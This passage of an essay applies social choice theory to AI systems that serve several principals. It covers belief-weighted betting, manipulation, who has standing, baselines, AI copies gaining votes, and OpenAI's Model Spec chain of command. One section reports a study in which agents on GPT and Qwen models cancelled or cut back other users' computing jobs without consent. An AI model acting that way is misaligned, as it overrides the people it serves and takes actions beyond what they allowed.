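The cake example shows how strong the temptation to misreport can be. Suppose Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red but tells the robot 50%, while Bob honestly says 10%. If the cake is red, Alice's weight is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.83, and she gets the whole cake. If it is green, her weight is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.36, which is just enough to get her half. She now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29.

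| | Bob honestly says 10% | Bob says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alice honestly says 90% | Alice 27, Bob 27 | Alice 18, Bob 29 |
| Alice says 50% | Alice 29, Bob 18 | Alice 20, Bob 20 |

Each of them does better by saying 50%, whatever the other says. If both say 50%, the robot always splits the cake and they lose the gains they expected from betting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a result that both consider worse.

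Some rules are strategy-proof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting their beliefs or values. In *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*, Bahel and Sprumont (2020) proved that if a strategy-proof rule for choosing an act from these reports selects an act whenever everyone likes it best, then in each state the chosen act must give somebody their favourite outcome.

The reports can influence who gets their way in which states. For example, a rule might let Bob decide if the cake is red and Alice decide if it is green, unless both would rather swap. With their original beliefs, Alice and Bob would swap and each would expect 27, so they can make an honest bet. But they can't have half a cake each under this rule, because that is nobody's favourite outcome. If their beliefs were 60/40, they would still swap, and each would expect only 18 instead of the 20 that splitting would give them.

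People also have to recognize that honesty is in their interest. In *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts*, Panda and Pramanik (2026) required this to be obvious, meaning that the worst possible result of an honest answer is at least as good as the best possible result of a dishonest one. They proved that this leaves only dictatorships. The requirement is hard to meet because the result for Alice also depends on what Bob likes best. If his favourite outcome is terrible for her, an honest answer can turn out worse for her than a lie would if he shared her favourite.

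Another approach is to reward good forecasts with something other than control. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) describes a system in which language models make forecasts and bet on them. Each participant does best by reporting its honest forecast and betting more when it expects to outscore the others by more. If it expects no advantage, it does best by betting nothing. This holds even if the participants have different beliefs and don't know each other's. But the proof assumes that they care only about their winnings. Ada also cares about what happens to the gates, so she might accept a loss on her bets to change the system's forecast.

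### Do the principals know what they disagree about?

The theorem assumes that each principal's beliefs are common knowledge and that neither wants to revise them further. By Aumann's theorem, if Ada and Ben still disagree at that point, they must have started with different priors.

Critch and Russell call this assumption critical. In the interview with Filan, Critch said that Aumann's theorem assumes a common prior and common knowledge, and that both assumptions are very far from true of real people. He doubted that people who disagree usually know what they disagree about. Two people might argue about privacy from AI systems until one predicts that a lack of privacy will cause distress and the other predicts that it won't. They may think they have found their disagreement when they actually mean different things by "distress".

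The assumption matters because when parties bet with unequal information, they can gain by keeping what they know secret. Suppose Ada has seen the barometer fall and Ben hasn't. If she tells him, he will raise his estimate of the chance of a storm, and she will gain less influence when the storm comes. So she has a reason not to tell him, even though the system would make better decisions if everyone knew. Critch suggests that principals might trade information for influence, so that Ben could give up some of his starting weight in return for what Ada knows. He would also like powerful institutions to have procedures for sharing information before they agree on a policy.

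The theorem also treats people as perfect Bayesians, who change their beliefs only when they observe something new. Real people also change their minds by thinking longer. If Ben realizes next month that he misjudged the evidence he already had, the system will still use his old prior.

### Losers who leave and heirs who never agreed

After 50 weeks and 20 storms, Ben has less than 1% of the weight. He might reasonably decide to build his own gate or stop paying for the system. Critch and Russell acknowledge that explicit bets will make agreements more successful only if the principals are willing to uphold those agreements after some bets have been settled. Desai and colleagues raise the same concern about parties who no longer expect the system to help them.

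If Ada knows that Ben can leave, she has a reason to accept smaller bets. *Complete Class* makes a similar point in its comments. Someone who gets no cooperation from the system has no reason to cooperate in return, so there may be strategic as well as moral reasons for a gentler rule. Taking away Ben's ability to leave would solve Ada's problem, but it would also remove his main protection against a policy he misunderstood.

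The case for holding people to their bets is even weaker when they never made any. Suppose Ben dies and his daughter inherits his share of the reservoir. She may be an excellent forecaster, but she would start with less than 1% of the weight because of her father's mistakes. The same would happen on a larger scale if two countries built a system that lasted for generations. Critch said he hoped we wouldn't lock in a future that left huge numbers of people, or many value systems, without a say in what AI does.

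Ada and Ben could reset the weights every few years, or whenever a share changes hands. They would lose the chance to make longer bets, but each new owner would start with a fair share of influence.

### Shared and merged AI systems

Critch and Russell hoped that their result would make people more willing to share AI systems. Their examples are an office assistant controlled by a whole team, household robots that belong to a family, and a security system for several companies or nations. In each case, the parties could have separate systems instead, and they will share one only if they prefer to.

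Some evidence now suggests that sharing an agent can help. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single AI agent serving several users with teams in which each user had their own agent. In one test, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, and teams whose agents could message each other achieved 30%. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. As teams grew, a smaller share of the agents did anything.

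The single agent also did better in the other three environments, but some of the gaps were easy to close. When the researchers gave the teams in a simulated clinic clearer instructions about booking urgent patients, the teams did better than the single agent had. The experiments support sharing a system, but they don't show how to divide control of it, because the users wanted different things without holding different priors, and the researchers decided how to score the overall result.

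Little work seems to build directly on Critch's theorem. In 2020, he said that individual researchers had taken an interest but there hadn't been much follow-up. *Contracts with Cooperating Principals* (2026) studies a related problem where several principals jointly hire one agent and offer it a payment that depends on all their results. Cooperation can't make the principals worse off as a group, because they could always ignore each other's results and deal with the agent separately. But this model adds up the principals' rewards and uses one set of probabilities, so it leaves out the disagreements that cause the weights to shift.

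The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights either. A system that serves only Ada from the beginning is Pareto-optimal, though Ben would never agree to it. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* points out that bargaining problems can have several norms that are efficient but incompatible. One party might insist on equal weights and another on equal gains over their fallbacks. Both parties could be reasonable and still fail to agree.

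Two AI systems might also face this problem if they decided to merge. One commenter on *Complete Class* proposes describing each system's preferences by a utility function over complete patterns of outcomes, which specify what happens in every possible world. Each function then includes that system's beliefs. If the two functions are U and V, any Pareto-optimal merged system must act as if it maximizes aU + bV for some a and b. When several policies tie for the highest sum, the two systems might have to choose between them at random to get the compromise they want.

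Another commenter objected that this describes a good agreement without explaining how to reach one. If two parties used a different bargaining procedure and reached a Pareto-optimal result, we could always find values of a and b that fit it. The bargaining would then determine the weights, which would depend on what each party could have done without the other.

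## Who is counted, and against what baseline

Ada and Ben have been the gate controller's principals from the start because they own the reservoir. The family that camps below the dam has had no say. Suppose everyone accepts Ben's 20% forecast, a flood would be 500 points worse for the family than no flood on the owners' scale, and the family is indifferent to everything else.

| | Release | Hold |
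|---|---|---|
| Ada | 68 | 80 |
| Ben | 20 | 90 |
| Sum for the owners | 88 | 170 |
| Family | 0 | −100 |
| Sum for all three | 88 | 70 |

Both owners prefer to hold the water, so if only they count, the weak Pareto condition requires the system to hold it. If the family counts too, the preference is no longer unanimous, and the equally weighted sum favours releasing the water.

The theorems don't determine which list is right. Arrow's theorem begins with a finite group of people, Harsanyi's sum runs from person 1 to person n, and the dictatorship results begin with people whose beliefs and values we already know. Leaving the family off the list has the same effect on the sum as giving them a weight of zero. The strong Pareto condition rules out a weight of zero only for people on the list.

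### Three decisions for the designer

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, separates three decisions that a designer has to make: standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are), and aggregation (how to combine them). The theorems mostly concern aggregation, but the results on manipulation also bear on measurement because they show when people have a reason to give false answers. The theorems all assume that standing has already been decided.

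Some designers want an AI to follow society's views so that they don't have to impose their own. Baum replies that society has no single combined view, because different answers to the three questions produce different ones. Designers can't leave the questions to the AI either, since any process for deciding who counts has to start with somebody's views, as it did when men in the United States first voted to give women the vote.

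*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) suggests deciding democratically how much weight each group gets, perhaps through a council advised by experts. Someone still has to choose the council, but every legislature has the same problem, and a designer who relies on an existing public institution imposes less than one who writes the list alone.

### People nobody asked

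Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its passengers. The passengers want to arrive sooner, while almost everyone else would benefit if the car used less energy. One study he cites found that a self-driving car's energy efficiency per mile could vary by 13% depending on its programming. Learning only from passengers leaves out the other people who breathe the car's pollution.

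Bachmann and colleagues count everyone the system affects as a stakeholder, which often means the general public. They would give stakeholders a say in whether to build the system, and let advocacy groups or regulators represent people who lack the technical knowledge. The difficulty is that the list of stakeholders then depends on what the system can do. If the gate controller can only release or hold water, a town far downstream has nothing at stake, but the town is affected if the controller can also drain the reservoir for repairs. The designer therefore has to choose the controller's options before listing the stakeholders, and the town has no say in that choice.

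A longer list can also include people whose influence we may not want. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and they soon taught it to be obscene. Designers could exclude antisocial people, but Baum points out that ideas about who is mentally unfit have changed dramatically over time. Excluding children under 15 would leave out about a quarter of humanity. Parents can speak for their children to some extent, but nobody has the same reason to speak for people who will live in 300 years.

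### People who don't exist yet

People usually care less about future generations than about the present one, so a system that learns only from living people will probably neglect those who come later. In 1963, the economist Stephen Marglin called it axiomatic that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members.

If future people have standing, someone alive today has to act as their proxy and estimate what they would want. Any mistake about each person is multiplied by the number of people. If a proxy for a million people misjudges how much each would value the reservoir by one unit, the sum is wrong by a million units. That could outweigh a difference of 900 units for each of a thousand living people.

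A sum also becomes harder to interpret when the number of people depends on the decision. Here are two plans for a settlement by the reservoir:

| Plan | People | Utility for each | Sum | Sum after adding 20 to each utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small settlement | 2 | 50 | 100 | 140 |
| Large settlement | 3 | 30 | 90 | 150 |

If the same people existed under both plans, adding 20 to everyone's utility wouldn't affect the ranking. In this case it adds 40 to one total and 60 to the other, which reverses the ranking. The designer therefore has to decide how good a life must be before adding it raises the total. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine that level, because it assumes a fixed group of people.

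### Should an AI system's own preferences count?

If the gate controller had preferences of its own, it might belong on the list too. Baum cites the legal scholar F. Patrick Hubbard, who argues that an AI should have legal standing if it has complex interaction skills, self-consciousness and the ability to pursue group benefits. On this view, denying standing to beings that deserve it as much as we do would undermine the egalitarian principles behind our own rights. Baum adds that the bar for moral standing should, if anything, be lower, since an individual's interests can matter even if it can't take part in a court case.

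The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy takes the opposite view, that we shouldn't build AI systems that would merit standing. He thinks machines should have no rights, so that people can use them freely as tools. This would avoid the problem if we could recognize such systems in advance and everyone refrained from building them. But Baum points out that these systems might be among the most capable, so giving them up could be a large loss.

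Another objection is that developers shape an AI's preferences. If Ada trains the controller to like releasing water and then gives its preference some weight, she is partly voting twice. This doesn't show that the controller's welfare is unimportant. Parents also shape their children's values, and we still count the children's preferences when they grow up. The comparison is limited, though, because Ada could make a thousand copies of the controller, while parents can't copy a grown child.

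With a 40% forecast, the owners' utilities summed to 140 for hold and 116 for release. Suppose the controller prefers release by 10 units on the same scale. Counting one or two copies of it wouldn't change the decision, but counting three would raise the total for release to 146. Anyone who could afford enough computers could win every decision by running more copies.

In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum warns that people could try to change society's combined values by changing who belongs to society, even through fertility policy or genocide. If AI systems counted as members, copying software would be a much quicker way to do this. This doesn't rule out giving AI systems standing. In his earlier paper, Baum wrote that it would arguably be unjust to disenfranchise them simply because they would outvote us, and compared this to the white minority's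 treatment of the black majority in apartheid South Africa.

One solution would be for all copies of a system to share a single weight. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't settle whether this is fair. If individuals have the same utility function, only their total weight affects the group's decisions, so three copies with a weight of 1 each have the same effect as one system with a weight of 3.

Sharing a weight makes sense for forecasts. If Ada puts the chance of a storm at 40% and Ben puts it at 20%, their average is 30%. Adding eight copies' forecasts of 60% raises the average to 54%, although eight copies provide no more evidence than one. Sharing a weight is harder to defend for welfare, because if each copy could suffer, three copies could suffer three times as much as one. The designer would also need to say how different two systems must be to count separately. Otherwise, an owner could make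 a small change to each copy and claim a new weight for it.

### Better for everyone, compared with what?

Perhaps the system could avoid choosing weights by doing only what makes everyone better off. That requires a baseline, a situation with which to compare each person's result. Suppose a shared system would supply 10 units of water, and Ada and Ben split any gain equally:

| Baseline | Ada at the baseline | Ben at the baseline | Ada with the system | Ben with the system |
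|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each relies on a private well | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Current use of the reservoir | 1 | 7 | 2 | 8 |

Each deal makes both owners better off than the baseline used to calculate it, but the first would leave Ben with 3 fewer units than he has now. Choosing a baseline therefore means deciding what each person is entitled to before the system arrives. Likewise, if the controller sometimes floods the campsite, the family may be worse off than under a careful human operator but better off than beside a river with no dam.

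For a very powerful AI, the obvious baseline is a world without it. Forum writers have debated a proposal in which a delegate for each person would negotiate over what the AI should do, but could consider only plans that everyone prefers to having no such AI. This limit protects people from others who want to hurt them. Suppose instead that if the talks failed, the AI would obey one of ten delegates at random. One delegate would choose a punishment worth −100 to Dave, and the other nine would leave him as he is. Failed talks would then be worth −10 to Dave on average, so he would accept any plan worth more than that to him, including some that hurt him. If the baseline is a world without the AI, he can insist on at least 0.

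A plan can sometimes meet this limit even if some people wish others harm. Suppose nine heretics and a fanatic have a machine that can make 20 cakes. Each heretic wants cake and no torture. The fanatic also wants cake, but wants the heretics tortured and loses one unit for every cake a heretic gets. If the fanatic gets 11 cakes and each heretic gets one, the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2 and each heretic gains 1. Everyone is better off and nobody is tortured, though the split isn't very fair.

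Bob is harder to satisfy because he believes that an AI with power over the world's future has a duty to punish heretics. He would rather have no such AI than one that neglects this duty, whatever else it offers him. Dave is a heretic who would rather have no AI than be punished. Every plan either punishes Dave or doesn't, so no plan is better for both of them than the baseline. Two such people among billions would be enough to leave the delegates with nothing to negotiate.

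Bob might stop wanting heretics to suffer if he knew more and thought longer, and proposals to follow people's extrapolated wishes rely on changes like this. Many people probably would change their minds, but these proposals avoid the problem only if everyone like Bob does. His wish needn't rest on a factual mistake or serve a further goal he could reach another way. If it is a basic moral conviction, new information might not change it. An extrapolation that removed it anyway might produce someone whose values Bob would find horrifying.

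The designer could also take Bob off the list, which would remove his veto. But everyone else would still have one, and whoever was hardest to satisfy could demand the largest concessions. A rule that requires an improvement for everyone therefore gives the most power to people who are nearly willing to go without the AI.

This baseline is also hard to apply to future people. A powerful AI would change who meets whom, and so who is born. If someone would not have existed without the AI, we can't ask whether they are better off with it.

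### Preferences about other people's lives

Milder wishes than Bob's can also cause problems, as in the story of Prude and Lewd, which illustrates Sen's liberal paradox. Suppose Ada and Ben both enjoy horror films, but each cares more about keeping the other from watching them. Each gains 1 from watching and 3 if the other doesn't watch.

| | Ben watches | Ben doesn't watch |
|---|---|---|
| Ada watches | Ada 1, Ben 1 | Ada 4, Ben 0 |
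| Ada doesn't watch | Ada 0, Ben 4 | Ada 3, Ben 3 |

If Ada has the right to decide what she watches, "only Ada watches" ranks above "neither watches". If Ben has the same right, "both watch" ranks above "only Ada watches". But Ada and Ben both prefer "neither watches" to "both watch", so the weak Pareto condition ranks "neither watches" above "both watch", which completes a cycle. Sen proved that no rule can handle every profile of preferences, respect unanimous strict preferences, give at least two people a protected choice like this, and always avoid cycles.

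If Ada and Ben had separate assistants that did as they were told, both would watch the films. A shared assistant that followed their common preference would block the films for both. They could also agree to give up the films, which would exercise their rights rather than violate them. But each would then be tempted to cheat, and a system that monitored their viewing might be worse than the films.

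A designer could ignore preferences about other people's lives. This would remove the cycle and Bob's veto, but the system would also ignore Ada's concern for the family below the dam. A narrower rule would ignore only wishes that conflict with what the other person wants for their own life. It would keep Ada's concern and drop Bob's wish to punish Dave. It would also drop a friend's wish that an addict would quit, so it still involves a moral judgment about when people may interfere with each other.

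### One system for everyone, or one for each person

Separate assistants let people control their own affairs, but their users still have to share water, money and time. In a test by Paliskara and colleagues with a shared computing budget, a single agent did better than a team with one agent per user. Across the whole study, they ran 77 scenarios, usually 20 times each, with up to five models in each environment.

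In one environment, four users each wanted a software fix included before a release deadline, but there wasn't time for all four fixes. In another, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, so an agent had to rebook someone else to make room. The clinic figures here are for patients whose details arrived over several calls.

| Environment and model | Single agent | Team whose agents could communicate |
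|---|---|---|
| Software release, Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Software release, Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 70% |
| Clinic, Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 45% |
| Clinic, GPT-5.6-sol | 93% | 57% |

The software figures are shares of the best possible plan's value, and the clinic figures show how often agents booked the urgent patient in time and rebooked the other patient. When patients gave all their details in one call, the clinic gap shrank to four points or less for three of the five models.

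Some failures had little to do with conflicting interests. In a third environment, groups of users shared a food order or a travel booking, and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In at least 94% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that made the purchase, but that agent had the message in view at the time in only 47% to 67% of those runs. The researchers then repeated the failed runs and stopped agents from checking out until they had read their messages. With this change, the teams honoured the request in 73% of the runs with Opus 5 and 62% with Sonnet 5, compared with 46% and 30% in repeats without it.

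Other results show a real conflict between the total value a group produces and each person's control over their own jobs. When teams shared a computing budget, agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The score adds up the value of finished work, so it reflects the value lost when a job is cancelled but not the owner's lack of consent.

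A mixed arrangement can work better than either. Paliskara and colleagues kept the separate agents and added a leader with no jobs of its own. With instructions to rank jobs by value, teams with a leader outperformed the single agent in groups of four and eight, though not in groups of sixteen. But the leader has to compare one user's work with another's, so someone still has to choose the weights.

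### A ranked order of authority

Developers of commercial AI models often deal with conflicting instructions by ranking the people who give them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, set out such a ranking as a "chain of command". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the order essentially unchanged in the October 2026 version.

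Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the boundaries, application developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within the limits set by both. Instructions at the highest level, called root, can come only from the Spec itself. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and context can override guidelines, which are weaker defaults ranked below those principles.

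OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists the five values that now organize the Spec: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under the Spec, models should consider how users might respond to overlooked consequences, and raise those consequences when appropriate. But the Spec also warns, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model that followed this guidance wouldn't override a user's actual instructions to serve the user's extrapolated wishes.

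We can describe a ranked order formally as a serial dictatorship, in which the system consults each party only when everyone above it is indifferent. For the gate controller, the order might be the manufacturer, then a water company, then Ada:

| Act | Manufacturer | Water company | Value to Ada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open every gate at once | forbids | – | 90 |
| Release | allows | forbids | 76 |
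| Half | allows | allows | 75 |
| Hold | allows | allows | 60 |

The system chooses half. The manufacturer is an Arrovian dictator, because any strict preference it has becomes the system's. But it is indifferent among the acts it allows, and the water company is indifferent between the last two, so Ada decides between those. The manufacturer would have no effect on the result if it forbade nothing, and would determine the result alone if it allowed only one act. The rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship, so the theorem doesn't show that the rule is inconsistent. Whether this kind of dictatorship is acceptable depends on what the manufacturer forbids and who can change those limits.

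The limits have to allow some risk. If the manufacturer preferred any reduction in the risk of flooding the campsite, however small, it would almost never be indifferent, so Ada would almost never decide anything. It could instead forbid acts with more than a 1% risk. But four acts that each carry an independent 0.9% risk carry a combined risk of about 3.5%, so the rule would also have to cover series of acts.

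OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a reason for leaving so much to users. It explains that the company aims to benefit humanity but doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. This is a good reason to keep the limits narrow, but it doesn't make the order neutral, because OpenAI still decides which moral questions to settle at the root level.

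A ranked order also leaves two gaps. If Ada and Ben are both users, the order doesn't determine which of them should prevail, so their preferences still have to be combined within the user level. And the family has no place in the order, so their safety depends on what the people who do have a place ask for or forbid. According to Newsroom America, the Spec's account of care includes attention to the circumstances of people the model affects. But the October update moved the principle of controlling and communicating side effects from the root level to the user level, where users can override it. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though he also reported an AI model's assessment that it made no practical difference. Rules against harm remain at higher levels, but bystanders have good reason to care which protections a user can override.

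### Are preferences the right thing to combine?

A more basic objection to all these arrangements is that they start from what people want or ask for, and those preferences may be too unstable or ill-informed to guide a powerful system. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh present gains and losses against future ones. The discount rates ran from −6%, which means valuing the future more than the present, to infinity, which means giving the future no weight. Much of this variation seemed to come from the studies' methods. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that observed her driving would speed up, while one that asked how she ought to drive would slow down.

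Some values don't fit on a scale. One person may think that nobody should ever be allowed to pollute heavily, and another that nobody should ever restrict how people drive. If both refuse any trade-off, adding up their utilities would require infinite values in opposite directions. The designer could limit everyone to finite utilities, but that would misrepresent what these people believe.

The alternative is to give the system standards that don't depend on anyone's preferences. A good dam engineer, for example, won't falsify gauge readings, however people might vote on it. Baum describes a more ambitious version, in which an AI maximizes the welfare of all sentient beings. Robots running a farm on this principle would count the animals' suffering even if no human asked them to.

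Defenders of preferences can reply that someone has to choose the standards, and people disagree about those too. A preference doesn't have to be a whim, since people can rank moral rules as well as outcomes. Bachmann and colleagues accept that democratic control involves more than adding up preferences, and expect that the public will need to deliberate to form views on technical choices. They use social choice theory to evaluate how those views affect the result.

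Another reply is to use the preferences people would have after careful reflection. Baum doubts that reflection always improves them. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, reasoned carefully from his view of harm and concluded that having children is wrong. If everyone acted on that conclusion, humanity would end. Designers would also have to choose between solitary reflection and group discussion, which can suffer from groupthink.

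Fixed standards seem most useful for matters that Ada and Ben shouldn't be able to trade away, such as honest gauge readings and the family's safety. They can't replace the owners' preferences altogether, because the controller can't learn from any professional code how much a drought matters to Ben.
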